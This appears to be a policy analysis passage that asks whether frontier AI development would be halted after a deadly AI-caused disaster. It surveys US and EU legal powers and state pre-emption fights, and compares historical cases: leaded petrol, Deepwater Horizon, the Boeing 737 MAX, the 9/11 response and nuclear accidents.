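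Hughes thought technology was subject to political control. Early in the twentieth century, greater London had 65 electricity companies and ten different frequencies, while Chicago had a single efficient system. British engineers were no worse than American ones, but Parliament had passed laws protecting the authority of local governments, which kept the systems small. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, by Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, adds that after a phase of momentum, large systems can enter later phases in which people fight over them and they shrink.

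### Who could order a developer to stop?

An official would need legal authority to stop a frontier developer after a disaster. The main existing powers in Europe and the United States mostly cover selling AI or reporting on it.

| Law | What officials can do | To whom | Does it reach training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model; fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU | No, only the EU market |
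| California's SB 53 | Fine a developer up to $1 million per violation | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if their annual revenue is above $500 million | Only through safety plans and reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Fine a developer up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Large frontier developers | Only through safety plans and reports |
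| Illinois's 2025 law on AI therapy | Fine an offender up to $10,000 per violation | Anyone who offers therapy by AI | No, only one use |
| US Defense Production Act | Put government orders first, allocate materials and facilities, demand information | Companies in the United States | Perhaps, by sending chips elsewhere |
| US emergency economic powers | Block transactions | People and companies under US jurisdiction, where there is a foreign interest | Only through the foreign link |
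| US emergency communications powers | Close wire communication facilities during war or the threat of war | Their operators | Untested |

The European Commission has the clearest power to act against a particular model. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a model that may pose a "systemic risk" and then demand its withdrawal from the European market. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But it exempts research and development before a model goes on sale, so a company in California could withdraw its model from Europe and train a stronger one at home.

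The Act also lets the Commission settle for a repair. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

California and New York both considered stronger AI laws than the ones they adopted. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have barred developers from training a model until they had a way to shut it down fully, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version left out that ban. Both states now require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York and usually 15 days in California. Officials would therefore learn about an accident quickly, but neither law requires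 developers to hold a licence that officials could revoke. Illinois went further by banning AI from providing therapy, but this stops one use of a model without affecting its development.

A US president could try to use emergency powers, though Congress wrote them for other purposes. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that Congress has to keep renewing, helps the government obtain what it needs for national defence. Joe Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make companies report their largest training runs, and Donald Trump revoked the order in 2025. A president could perhaps use the Act to redirect chips to other customers, but that would be an odd way to stop a training run, and the companies would sue.

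The emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, so they would be more useful against a Chinese developer than against Corvane. The communications power appears broad enough to cover closing a data centre, but no court has decided whether it does. Judges can reject claims of presidential power, as in 1952, when the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during a war.

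The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has made companies destroy AI models. In 2021 it required a photo app company to delete facial recognition models it had built from customers' pictures without proper consent. That remedy dealt with a broken promise to customers, and it would be hard to extend to every developer. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary and creates no new power to stop them.

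No American official therefore has clear authority to order every frontier developer to stop training. A president might give the order anyway, and companies might obey it while preparing a legal challenge. But a lasting halt would almost certainly require a new law.

### The fight over state laws

Much of the AI industry has been trying to limit the rules that states can add, mainly through federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, claims that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. The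 association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

The industry has also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. AI companies do not all want the same policies, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

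Attempts to pre-empt state AI laws have so far mostly failed in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December Trump issued an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

This kind of pressure can work without a ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court had decided the cases. The privacy group EPIC, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), criticized the new version for removing "many important safety and testing requirements".

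In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a national law that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The bill they introduced in July covered developers training models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected in a debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

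If a disaster happened while such a law was in force, a state could not respond by tightening its own rules in those areas and would have to wait for Congress to act.

The industry's position weakened in November. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Trahan published a summary of a new version in which stricter state laws would remain in force. Governors also asked Congress to let states keep regulating how people use AI, but PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* shows that they wanted Washington to handle national and international risks. Under that division, stopping frontier development would be Washington's responsibility.

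### What the United States did after 11 September 2001

The US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 is the best evidence that a frightened government can do much more than repair a fault. A narrow response would have stopped at locking cockpit doors and screening passengers better, but the government went much further.

Within hours of the first crash on September 11, 2001, officials ordered some 4,500 aircraft to land or leave American airspace. Three days later Congress authorised military force against those responsible, with only one member voting against. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, 45 days after the attacks. By the end of 2002 Congress had created the Department of Homeland Security from all or part of 22 existing agencies.

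Investigators used the new powers for much more than terrorism. The Patriot Act let them search a home and tell the owner later. In the 2013 fiscal year they made 11,129 requests for such searches or for extensions, and only 51 concerned terrorism. Congress had set 16 parts of the Act to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Downs's cycle gives no reason to expect Congress to make such powers permanent as the fear that produced them fades.

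Legal gaps would therefore not necessarily protect AI developers. Congress rewrote surveillance law in six weeks with the Patriot Act, partly because, as Kingdon's theory would predict, the Justice Department had wanted some of the act's powers for years and could supply drafts. Congress could ban large training runs as quickly, but only if someone had already drafted a ban that officials wanted.

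The government also helped the airlines, whose planes the hijackers had used as weapons. Flights resumed on 13 September, and nine days later Bush signed a law that offered the airlines $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. The government wanted Americans flying again while it pursued its enemies. After an AI-aided attack by terrorists or a foreign state, officials could act just as forcefully and still pay AI companies to keep working. They would be more likely to act against the companies if an AI system had caused the deaths without an attacker and they feared another system might do the same within weeks.

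## What happened to profitable technologies after deadly accidents?

Older industries can help test whether commercial and institutional pressures keep a technology in use after a disaster. After deadly accidents, sales of leaded petrol stopped in 1925, drilling of deepwater oil wells in the Gulf of Mexico stopped in 2010, and airlines stopped flying the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. All three resumed within two years, though some countries kept the MAX out of service for longer.

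### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 engineers at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engines from "knocking", a form of uneven burning that wastes power. Without knock, carmakers could build more powerful engines. Thomas Midgley, who led the work, calculated in 1923 that the additive could bring in about $36 million a year, according to *Ethyl*, a history of the fuel (Kovarik, 2005). Leaded petrol went on sale that February. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey later formed the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive, and the chemical company DuPont made much of the lead compound.

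Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1922, a chemist warned the US Public Health Service that the new leaded gasoline could seriously threaten public health, according to *A 'Gift of God'?*, Rosner and Markowitz's 1985 study of the controversy. One official wanted experiments, but the head of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use of the fuel would reveal whether it was dangerous.

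Tetraethyl lead first harmed the workers who made it. In concentrated form, it passes through the skin and lungs and attacks the nervous system. So many men at DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, hallucinated insects that workers called the plant "the House of the Butterflies". Several workers died there and at a General Motors site in Dayton, Ohio, from September 1923 onwards, but few outsiders connected the deaths. Then, in five days at the end of October 1924, five of the 49 men at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey died and 35 others fell seriously ill. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group, counted 11 deaths and 149 poisonings across the industry by May 1925. Kovarik's figures add up to at least 19 deaths.

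The companies blamed the workers. Midgley told reporters that the men had ignored instructions, then washed his hands in the fluid and said he would happily do it every day. The year before, he had spent a long holiday in Florida recovering from lead poisoning. The county prosecutor thought many of the men had not known the danger, but a grand jury investigation ended without charges. New Jersey closed the Bayway plant, and several cities and states banned the fuel, New York City for more than three years.

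On 5 May 1925 the Ethyl Corporation suspended sales. Two weeks later the Surgeon General, who headed the Public Health Service, brought companies, doctors and trade unionists to Washington for a one-day conference.

Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that might make each gallon go 50 per cent further. He said it would be a blunder to abandon it because of fears, and that only proven facts could justify stopping. Robert Kehoe, a scientist who worked for the industry, promised that sales would end at once if anyone showed an actual hazard. Both men put the burden of proof on the critics. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, pointed out that car accidents killed about one person a day in Detroit and nobody had banned cars.

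Alice Hamilton, a Harvard professor and one of the country's leading authorities on lead, replied that lead builds up slowly in the body and seldom causes striking symptoms. She knew of no trade that had made lead entirely safe, even in factories with conscientious owners and doctors. She said an owner might manage the danger inside one plant, but nobody could do so across the whole United States. She urged the chemists to find something else. She recalled that British factories in the First World War had coated fighter planes with a varnish whose solvent killed 12 workers. Although Britain was desperately short of fighters, it had its chemists work on the problem and replaced the solvent in 1917.

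Another Harvard doctor, Joseph Aub, calculated that if all American petrol contained the additive, cars would spread 50,000 tons of lead across the country every year. He wanted proof that this was harmless before sales resumed. But the Surgeon General had no legal power to ban the fuel. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, complained that the government would have had that power if petrol were a food.

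The conference asked the Surgeon General to appoint a committee, which had about seven months to report. It oversaw a study of 252 men in Ohio, of whom 134 had driven cars that ran on leaded petrol or handled the fuel at garages and filling stations. Some had slightly damaged red blood cells, but none had obvious signs of lead poisoning. *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel if regulations controlled its use.

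That was a weak test. With no clear case among 134 exposed men, the true rate of poisoning could still have been as high as about

3 ÷ 134 ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 per cent. Burnham had counted roughly three-quarters of a million Americans who worked as drivers or in garages and filling stations. The study was therefore consistent with some 17,000 poisonings among them, and it covered two years of exposure at most. The committee knew its limits. It warned that longer use might cause chronic diseases "of a less obvious character", and it asked Congress to pay for further research.

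Sales resumed in June 1926, after a 13-month halt. Ethyl now had the fluid mixed into petrol before it reached filling stations, so attendants no longer handled the concentrate. The company also limited the dose, dyed the fuel and put warning signs on the pumps. The government never carried out the follow-up research the committee wanted. Ethyl paid for its own research, and Kehoe dominated the field for about 40 years.

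According to Kovarik, about 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976. In 1973, when the lead content of petrol peaked, American refiners used about 200,000 tons of lead a year, four times the amount that had worried Aub.

Leaded petrol was phased out for reasons that had little to do with the deaths of the 1920s. A 1970 law forced carmakers to cut exhaust pollution, and they chose to use catalytic converters, which are ruined by lead. The Environmental Protection Agency began restricting lead in petrol in 1973. Ethyl sued, but in 1976 a court ruled that the agency did not have to prove actual harm before acting. By then researchers were linking lead to poor school performance. The average level of lead in young American children's blood fell by more than three-quarters between the mid-1970s and 1996, when the United States banned the last leaded petrol for ordinary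 road vehicles.

In 1986, Japan became the first country to ban leaded petrol completely, according to Our World in Data. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) counted 117 countries still using it in 2002. Algeria was the last to stop, in July 2021, 95 years after American sales resumed. DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021) reported UNEP's estimate that ending its use prevents 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

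### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas surged up a nearly finished BP well off the coast of Louisiana and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP had hired from Transocean. Eleven workers died. Oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days before engineers capped the well, about 1,500 metres below the surface.

Investigators found that the cement at the bottom of the well had failed and that the crew had misread a pressure test. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that should have cut and sealed the pipe, also failed. A presidential commission criticised BP, its contractors and the government's own regulator. In 2014 a federal judge assigned 67 per cent of the blame to BP, 30 per cent to Transocean and 3 per cent to Halliburton, which supplied the cement.

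At the end of May 2010 the Obama administration suspended drilling of new deepwater wells, which idled 33 rigs. Wells already producing oil kept operating. Several companies that serviced the rigs sued, and in June Martin Feldman, a federal judge in New Orleans, blocked the suspension. He thought the government had failed to explain why an accident on one rig made the others dangerous, and asked whether all aeroplanes were a danger because one was. The government issued a new order in July.

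Many people in Louisiana opposed the moratorium too, although the oil was washing up on their coast. In July more than 10,000 people rallied against it in Lafayette, less than a week after engineers had stopped the leak. Oil and fishing were two of the region's main sources of work. The spill had closed much of the fishery, and the moratorium threatened the oil jobs as well.

The government lifted its order on 12 October, after four and a half months. But until 28 February 2011 it did not approve any well of the kind it had suspended, so the stop effectively lasted nine months. Before getting approval, companies had to have engineers certify their well designs and independent inspectors check their blowout preventers. They also had to show that they could quickly cap a runaway well in deep water. In April 2010 nobody had equipment ready for that, so the oil companies had to build it.

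The Minerals Management Service had both collected the government's oil revenue and enforced safety rules. The administration broke it up and gave safety enforcement to a separate bureau.

BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter over the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2012, and by 2018 it put the total cost of the disaster at about $65 billion before tax. The US government barred BP from new federal contracts, including oil leases, in November 2012. It lifted the ban in March 2014, and BP won new leases in the Gulf of Mexico the following week.

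Oil production in the federal waters of the Gulf fell from about 1.55 million barrels a day in 2010 to 1.25 million in 2013, partly because companies had drilled fewer new wells and partly because old ones were producing less. In 2019 it reached a record of about 1.9 million.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa and killed 157. The MAX was the newest version of an airliner that Boeing had sold since the 1960s.

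The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. In both crashes, that sensor gave false readings, and the software repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

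After the first crash, much of the blame fell on Lion Air's maintenance and its crew. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash, three months later, made pilot error a much less convincing explanation. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the United States followed on 13 March, after most other countries.

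A committee of the US House of Representatives later blamed both Boeing and the FAA, which had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. Boeing also had a financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator before moving to the MAX.

Before the 737 MAX could return to service, Boeing had to make MCAS compare readings from both sensors, act only once each time the nose rose too high, and never push the nose down with more force than a pilot could counter by pulling back. Pilots had to train in a simulator after all. The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023.

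Boeing kept building the 737 MAX for most of 2019 and parked about 400 that it could not deliver. It stopped production in January 2020 and restarted in May. The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion, and its chief executive lost his job. In 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA, but most of that, $1.77 billion, was compensation for airlines.

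Customers cancelled more than 600 orders for the 737 MAX in 2020, when the pandemic had also reduced air travel, but Ryanair ordered 75 more that December. Boeing's deliveries of 737-family aircraft fell from 580 in 2018 to 43 in 2020, then recovered to 447 in 2025. At the end of 2025, Boeing had unfilled orders for more than 4,000 more. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it. Nobody died, and the aircraft that the FAA grounded began flying again within three weeks.

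### What brought them back

| | Leaded petrol | Gulf drilling | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 11 to at least 19, by different counts | 11 | 346 |
| Length of the stop | 13 months | 4½ months officially, 9 in practice | 20 months in the United States |
| Possible substitute | Other fuel blends, which the industry dismissed | Oil from elsewhere | The Airbus A320neo, with a queue of several years |
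| Fault that someone could fix | In the factories, but not in the exhaust | Mostly | Yes |

Leaded petrol returned largely because officials accepted that nothing else would work. Kovarik shows that the companies knew this was false. Midgley had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene were known to reduce knock. Four months after the conference, Howard told a colleague at General Motors that benzene blends reduced knock as well as leaded petrol or better. The organisers had planned to hear from people who claimed to have found safer additives, but decided at the last minute that substitutes were outside the conference's scope.

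The British varnish suggests how much having a replacement mattered. Britain needed fighter planes in 1917 far more than American drivers needed quieter engines in 1925, but its government gave up the solvent after 12 deaths, while keeping the planes, because chemists could replace it. So whether a technology "survives" an accident depends partly on how broadly someone defines it. Aviation carried on without the solvent, just as the MAX carried on without the original MCAS. After an AI disaster, the agent that caused it would be like the solvent, and frontier AI would be more like aviation.

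Drilling resumed in the Gulf after the BP spill mainly because the oil was worth so much, roughly $45 billion a year at 2010 prices. Other companies, which had not caused the spill, had rigs waiting, and the government earned royalties. BP's guilt may even have helped those companies, because people could be furious with BP and still want its competitors back at work. Engineers had also identified what went wrong, but that alone would hardly have persuaded anyone to drill again if the oil had been worthless.

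The MAX had the clearest fault of the three, and a regulator could test the repair. But Boeing was willing to spend 20 months and some $20 billion returning it to service only because thousands of orders depended on it. Its customers had little choice. Airbus had already sold several years' production of its competing aircraft, and switching would have meant retraining pilots and mechanics, especially at Southwest, which flew only 737s.

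Businesses that use AI are probably less locked in for now. A company can often switch from one developer's model to another's in weeks, which would hurt the developer responsible for a disaster. The industry would suffer less, because most of those customers would still buy AI.

Fixing an identifiable fault can also make people less concerned about a larger danger, and leaded petrol is the best example. The factory deaths had a visible cause, and the companies dealt with it by keeping workers and garage staff away from the concentrate. After that, Hamilton and Henderson, whose main concern was the exhaust, no longer had factory deaths to draw attention to their warnings. The fix was real, but it removed the smaller problem. Similarly, if an AI company fixed the agent that caused a blackout, people could become less worried about a more serious danger that nobody had yet seen.

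### What the accidents changed

These industries all changed after their accidents. After 2010 an oil company could no longer drill in deep water without access to equipment for capping a blowout, and safety regulation moved to a new bureau that did not collect royalties. The spill also kept drillers out of some places. Three weeks before the explosion, Barack Obama had announced plans to open parts of the Atlantic and the eastern Gulf to drilling, but his administration dropped those plans in December.

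The crashes changed how the United States approves aircraft. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the employees who certify aircraft on its behalf. For almost six years FAA inspectors, instead of Boeing's staff, approved each new MAX before delivery. After the panel blew out in 2024, the FAA capped production at 38 aircraft a month and raised the limit only in October 2025. The MAX survived, but Boeing lost a good deal of its market to Airbus, whose A320 family overtook the 737 that same month as the most delivered airliner in history.

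The deaths of the 1920s changed less. They led to safer manufacturing of tetraethyl lead, and Hamilton thought it was progress that the heads of large companies had to defend themselves in public at all. But Congress did not pass the law Henderson wanted. Federal officials gained broad powers over industrial chemicals only in 1976, half a century after the conference.

### The trouble with choosing survivors

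These three cases cannot show how often technologies survive deadly accidents, because they are here precisely because they survived.

Suppose nine in ten profitable technologies survive a deadly accident. Three cases picked at random would all be survivors 73 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent if only three in ten survive. Three random survivors would therefore favour the higher rate by a factor of 27. But someone who deliberately looks for three survivors will find them whichever rate is true, so finding them is no evidence about the rate.

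These cases refute the idea that a deadly accident always ends a technology, because one counterexample is enough. They can also be used to trace how each technology recovered, but with caution, because the same causes may have been present in technologies that failed. Passenger airships, for example, had paying customers and an obvious fault, the use of hydrogen, but they never recovered.

The accidents were also smaller than the disasters people fear from AI. All three together killed fewer than 400 people, compared with 3,000 in the imagined Midwest blackout. Most people who heard about the deaths at Bayway or on the Deepwater Horizon had no reason to think they might die the same way, since the victims were workers in dangerous jobs. Passengers could imagine themselves on a MAX, and it was halted for longer than the other two technologies.

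## Did accidents stop nuclear power?

Nuclear power is the best-known example of a technology that accidents may have stopped. A 2022 post on the online forum LessWrong, *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, uses it to argue that a disaster would do much the same to AI. Anti-nuclear activists had warned for years that American reactors were unsafe, and nuclear scientists had replied that a meltdown was impossible. Then, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. According to the post, activists then won regulations so strict that new plants no longer made economic sense, although nobody could show that the accident had killed anyone.

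The post was a reply to people who expected governments to shrug off an AI disaster as they had COVID-19. Its author thinks the comparison fails because a virus is natural, while a meltdown gives people "scapegoats and an industry to blame". Google and Facebook were already unpopular. The author thinks AI research would have come close to shutting down if the media could have blamed a big technology company's AI laboratory for millions of deaths.

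### The orders had already dried up

The accident at Three Mile Island released little radiation. People living within 16 kilometres received about one twenty-fifth of the dose that a European gets from natural sources in a year, according to figures collected in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013). The accident still reduced public support for building new plants, which fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979 in CBS News polls cited in *Three Mile Island and the Exaggerated Risk of Nuclear Power*.

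But the annual counts in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* show that American reactor orders fell before the 1979 accident, which suggests that the accident did not cause the collapse in reactor building.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Reactors able to operate at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 14 | 0 | 20 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 22 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 27 |
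| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 63 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 67 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 71 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 75 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 78 |

Electricity companies ordered 108 reactors in the three years to 1974 and only 13 in the next four years. By the end of 1978 they had also cancelled 53 reactors, more than two-fifths of all cancellations up to 2003. They eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 onwards.

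The main reason was that Americans needed fewer power stations than power companies had expected. Demand for the steady supply that large plants provide had grown by 6 or 7 per cent a year in the 1960s. After the oil crisis of 1973, people used energy more carefully. Consumption figures in *United States of America*, a country profile by the International Atomic Energy Agency, imply that electricity use grew by 4.2 per cent a year in the 1970s and 3.1 per cent in the 1980s. A company whose sales grow by 7 per cent a year has to double its capacity in ten years, about the time it took to plan and build a reactor, but a company growing by 3 per cent a year needs only a third more capacity over the same period.

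In the second half of 1974, companies postponed about half of all American nuclear projects. An official report from that year, quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, attributed the delays to worsening finances and lower forecasts of demand.

High interest rates hurt reactors more than other power stations, because most of the cost comes before the plant sells any electricity. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion when it starts building and repays nothing until the plant opens. It will owe $1.5 billion after six years at 7 per cent interest, or $3.9 billion after 12 years at 12 per cent. Real companies borrow in stages, so their debts grow more slowly, but a long delay at a high interest rate could still ruin a project.

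### What the accident added

The accident caused some of those delays. Regulators demanded changes to plants already under construction, and local opponents fought harder, so it is hard to say how much of the decline was economic and how much was political. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics, while coal plants did not. This is consistent with opponents driving up the cost of reactors, though those states may also have differed in other ways.

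The annual counts give a rough idea of the accident's effect. In the five years before it, American companies cancelled 46 of the 203 reactors that were on order or under construction at the start of the period or ordered during it, or 23 per cent. In the five years from 1979, they cancelled 54 of the 125 that were on order or under construction at the end of 1978, or 43 per cent, which is nearly twice the earlier rate. Interest rates peaked in the same years, so the accident probably accounts for only part of the increase. Companies eventually cancelled 71 of the 125 and completed 51, and the other three stood unfinished in 2003.

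After Three Mile Island, regulators required a workable evacuation plan for the area around every plant. The effect of this rule is easiest to see at Shoreham, on Long Island. Suffolk County decided in 1983 that residents could not evacuate safely and refused to take part in the planning, and the governor of New York supported it. The plant, which had cost nearly $6 billion, got its full-power licence in April 1989 and closed for good two months later. Without the rule, the county would have had much less power to oppose it.

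American companies finished many of the reactors they had already started. The country's nuclear plants generated 255 billion kilowatt-hours in 1979 and 577 billion in 1990, and their share of its electricity rose from 11 to 19 per cent. But no company started building another reactor until 2013.

The 2022 post is therefore wrong about what started the decline. Its explanation of why the decline lasted so long is more plausible, because stricter rules and more determined opponents made it harder for the industry to recover when interest rates fell.

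### Two attempts to measure the effect

Csereklyei tried to separate the effect of accidents from other influences, using data on 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. She measured how much reactor capacity each country began building each year. Her model predicted this amount from the previous year's construction and energy use, and estimated how far the actual amount departed from the prediction after each of three accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and a 1969 meltdown in a small experimental reactor at Lucens, Switzerland.

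Three Mile Island had a large negative effect in the United States but none that she could detect worldwide. Chernobyl had a worldwide coefficient of −0.82. Because the model uses logarithms, construction after the accident was

*e*^−0.82 ≈ 0.44

of what it would otherwise have been, a fall of about 56 per cent. When Csereklyei allowed for a general downward trend over the whole period, the coefficient shrank to −0.54, or a fall of 42 per cent.

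These figures are less reliable than they look. For each country, Csereklyei let the effect of each accident last for however many years best fitted the data, which meant trying 30,504 combinations. Trying that many will produce some strong effects by chance. In her results, the small Swiss accident apparently held back Chinese construction until 2004, which she agrees is unlikely.

She also found that interest rates and inflation made no clear difference, even in the United States. That seems to contradict the economic explanation, but companies often started construction years after ordering a reactor, so a rise in interest rates could stop orders long before it showed up in her data. Her estimate of the accident effect in the United States covers every year from 1979 to 2009, so it would include the effect of anything else that discouraged companies from building reactors then, such as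 slow growth in demand.

In a preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) compared how many operating reactors democracies and other countries added per year. They studied the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant, 15 of which were democracies in 1985. Before Chernobyl, the average democracy added about one reactor a year. Afterwards, its yearly growth was lower by 0.7 to 1.2 reactors, depending on what else the researchers took into account. In the other 19 countries, yearly growth fell by at most 0.3 reactors.

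Reactors start operating about ten years after the decision to build them. When Chernobyl exploded in 1986, American companies had not ordered a reactor for eight years, so growth in the number of American reactors would soon have stopped even without the accident. The number rose from 101 at the end of 1986 to 112 in 1990, according to the Energy Information Administration, although Makarin and colleagues write that it stopped growing after Chernobyl. Companies cancelled only seven orders after 1986. France, another democracy in the sample, already got about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors and had little need for more. Some of the gap between democracies and other countries may therefore reflect when they started building.

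Makarin and colleagues' evidence on lobbying is more useful. They matched 37,203 decisions by members of Congress on nuclear bills with the members' donations from coal, oil and gas companies. Before Chernobyl, members who received more of this money were no less likely to vote for nuclear power. Afterwards, they were less likely to vote for it and more likely to vote against it. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but no more likely to speak about other dangers to the public. Donors may have favoured politicians who were already changing their minds. Still, the pattern suggests that Chernobyl gave nuclear power's competitors a chance to use influence they already had. In an earlier summary, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, Qian (2023) adds that democracies with large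 fossil fuel reserves slowed down more.

### Why some countries stopped and others did not

Chernobyl was far worse than Three Mile Island. The explosion of 26 April 1986 tore open a reactor that had no containment building, and radioactive dust fell across much of Europe. Soviet authorities evacuated about 115,000 people in the first weeks and resettled another 200,000 later. At Fukushima, in Japan, a tsunami about 14 metres high knocked out the cooling systems on 11 March 2011, and three reactors melted down. About 160,000 people fled.

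Governments saw the same two accidents and drew very different conclusions.

| Country | After Chernobyl | After Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Closed its four plants following a referendum in 1987 | Voters rejected a return in a second referendum |
| Germany | Finished some reactors but started no more | Shut eight reactors in 2011 and the last three in 2023 |
| Japan | Kept building | Shut every reactor, then restarted 15 by 2026 |
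| France | Finished its programme | Kept most of its reactors |
| South Korea | Kept building | Kept building, despite a plan to phase out nuclear power between 2017 and 2022 |
| China | Went ahead with its first plants | Suspended approvals for 19 months, then resumed |

These choices depended heavily on what each country could use instead. Italy got only a small share of its electricity from its four plants and could import more from its neighbours. Germany had plenty of coal and, by 2011, a growing supply of wind and solar power. France had little coal, oil or gas, and had built its reactors after the 1973 oil crisis to avoid depending on foreign fuel. Closing them would have meant replacing most of its electricity supply. South Korea also imports nearly all its fuel, and it can't import electricity in a shortage because its grid isn't connected to any neighbour's.

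Ukraine is the most striking example of how much energy security matters, because it kept nuclear power after suffering the worst accident in the industry's history. Its parliament banned new reactors in 1990 but lifted the ban in 1993, when the country was desperately short of energy. Chernobyl's other reactors went back into service after the accident, and the last ran until December 2000. *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown*, in The Nation, describes how Ukraine later extended the lives of its ageing Soviet reactors. Nuclear plants supplied more than half of the country's electricity, according to a post by the Kennan Institute, which studies the region.

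Voters also had more influence in some countries than in others. Italians could force a referendum on nuclear power. In *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout*, Mehic (2020) found that Swedish voters in places with more Chernobyl fallout were more likely to support the anti-nuclear Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988. Germany's government had extended the lives of its reactors only months before Fukushima, but it reversed that policy within days of the accident, just before an important state election that the Greens went on to win. China's leadership could suspend and resume reactor approvals without asking voters.

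But not all democracies gave up nuclear power, and some that decided to do so later reversed the decision. Swedes voted in 1980 to phase it out, and parliament set 2010 as the deadline, but Sweden still has six working reactors. In Finland, the share of people with a positive view of nuclear energy fell from 35 to 22 per cent after Chernobyl, but in 2005 the country became the first to start building a large reactor of a new European design. Public opposition seems to have mattered most in countries that had other sources of electricity.

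### The return of nuclear power

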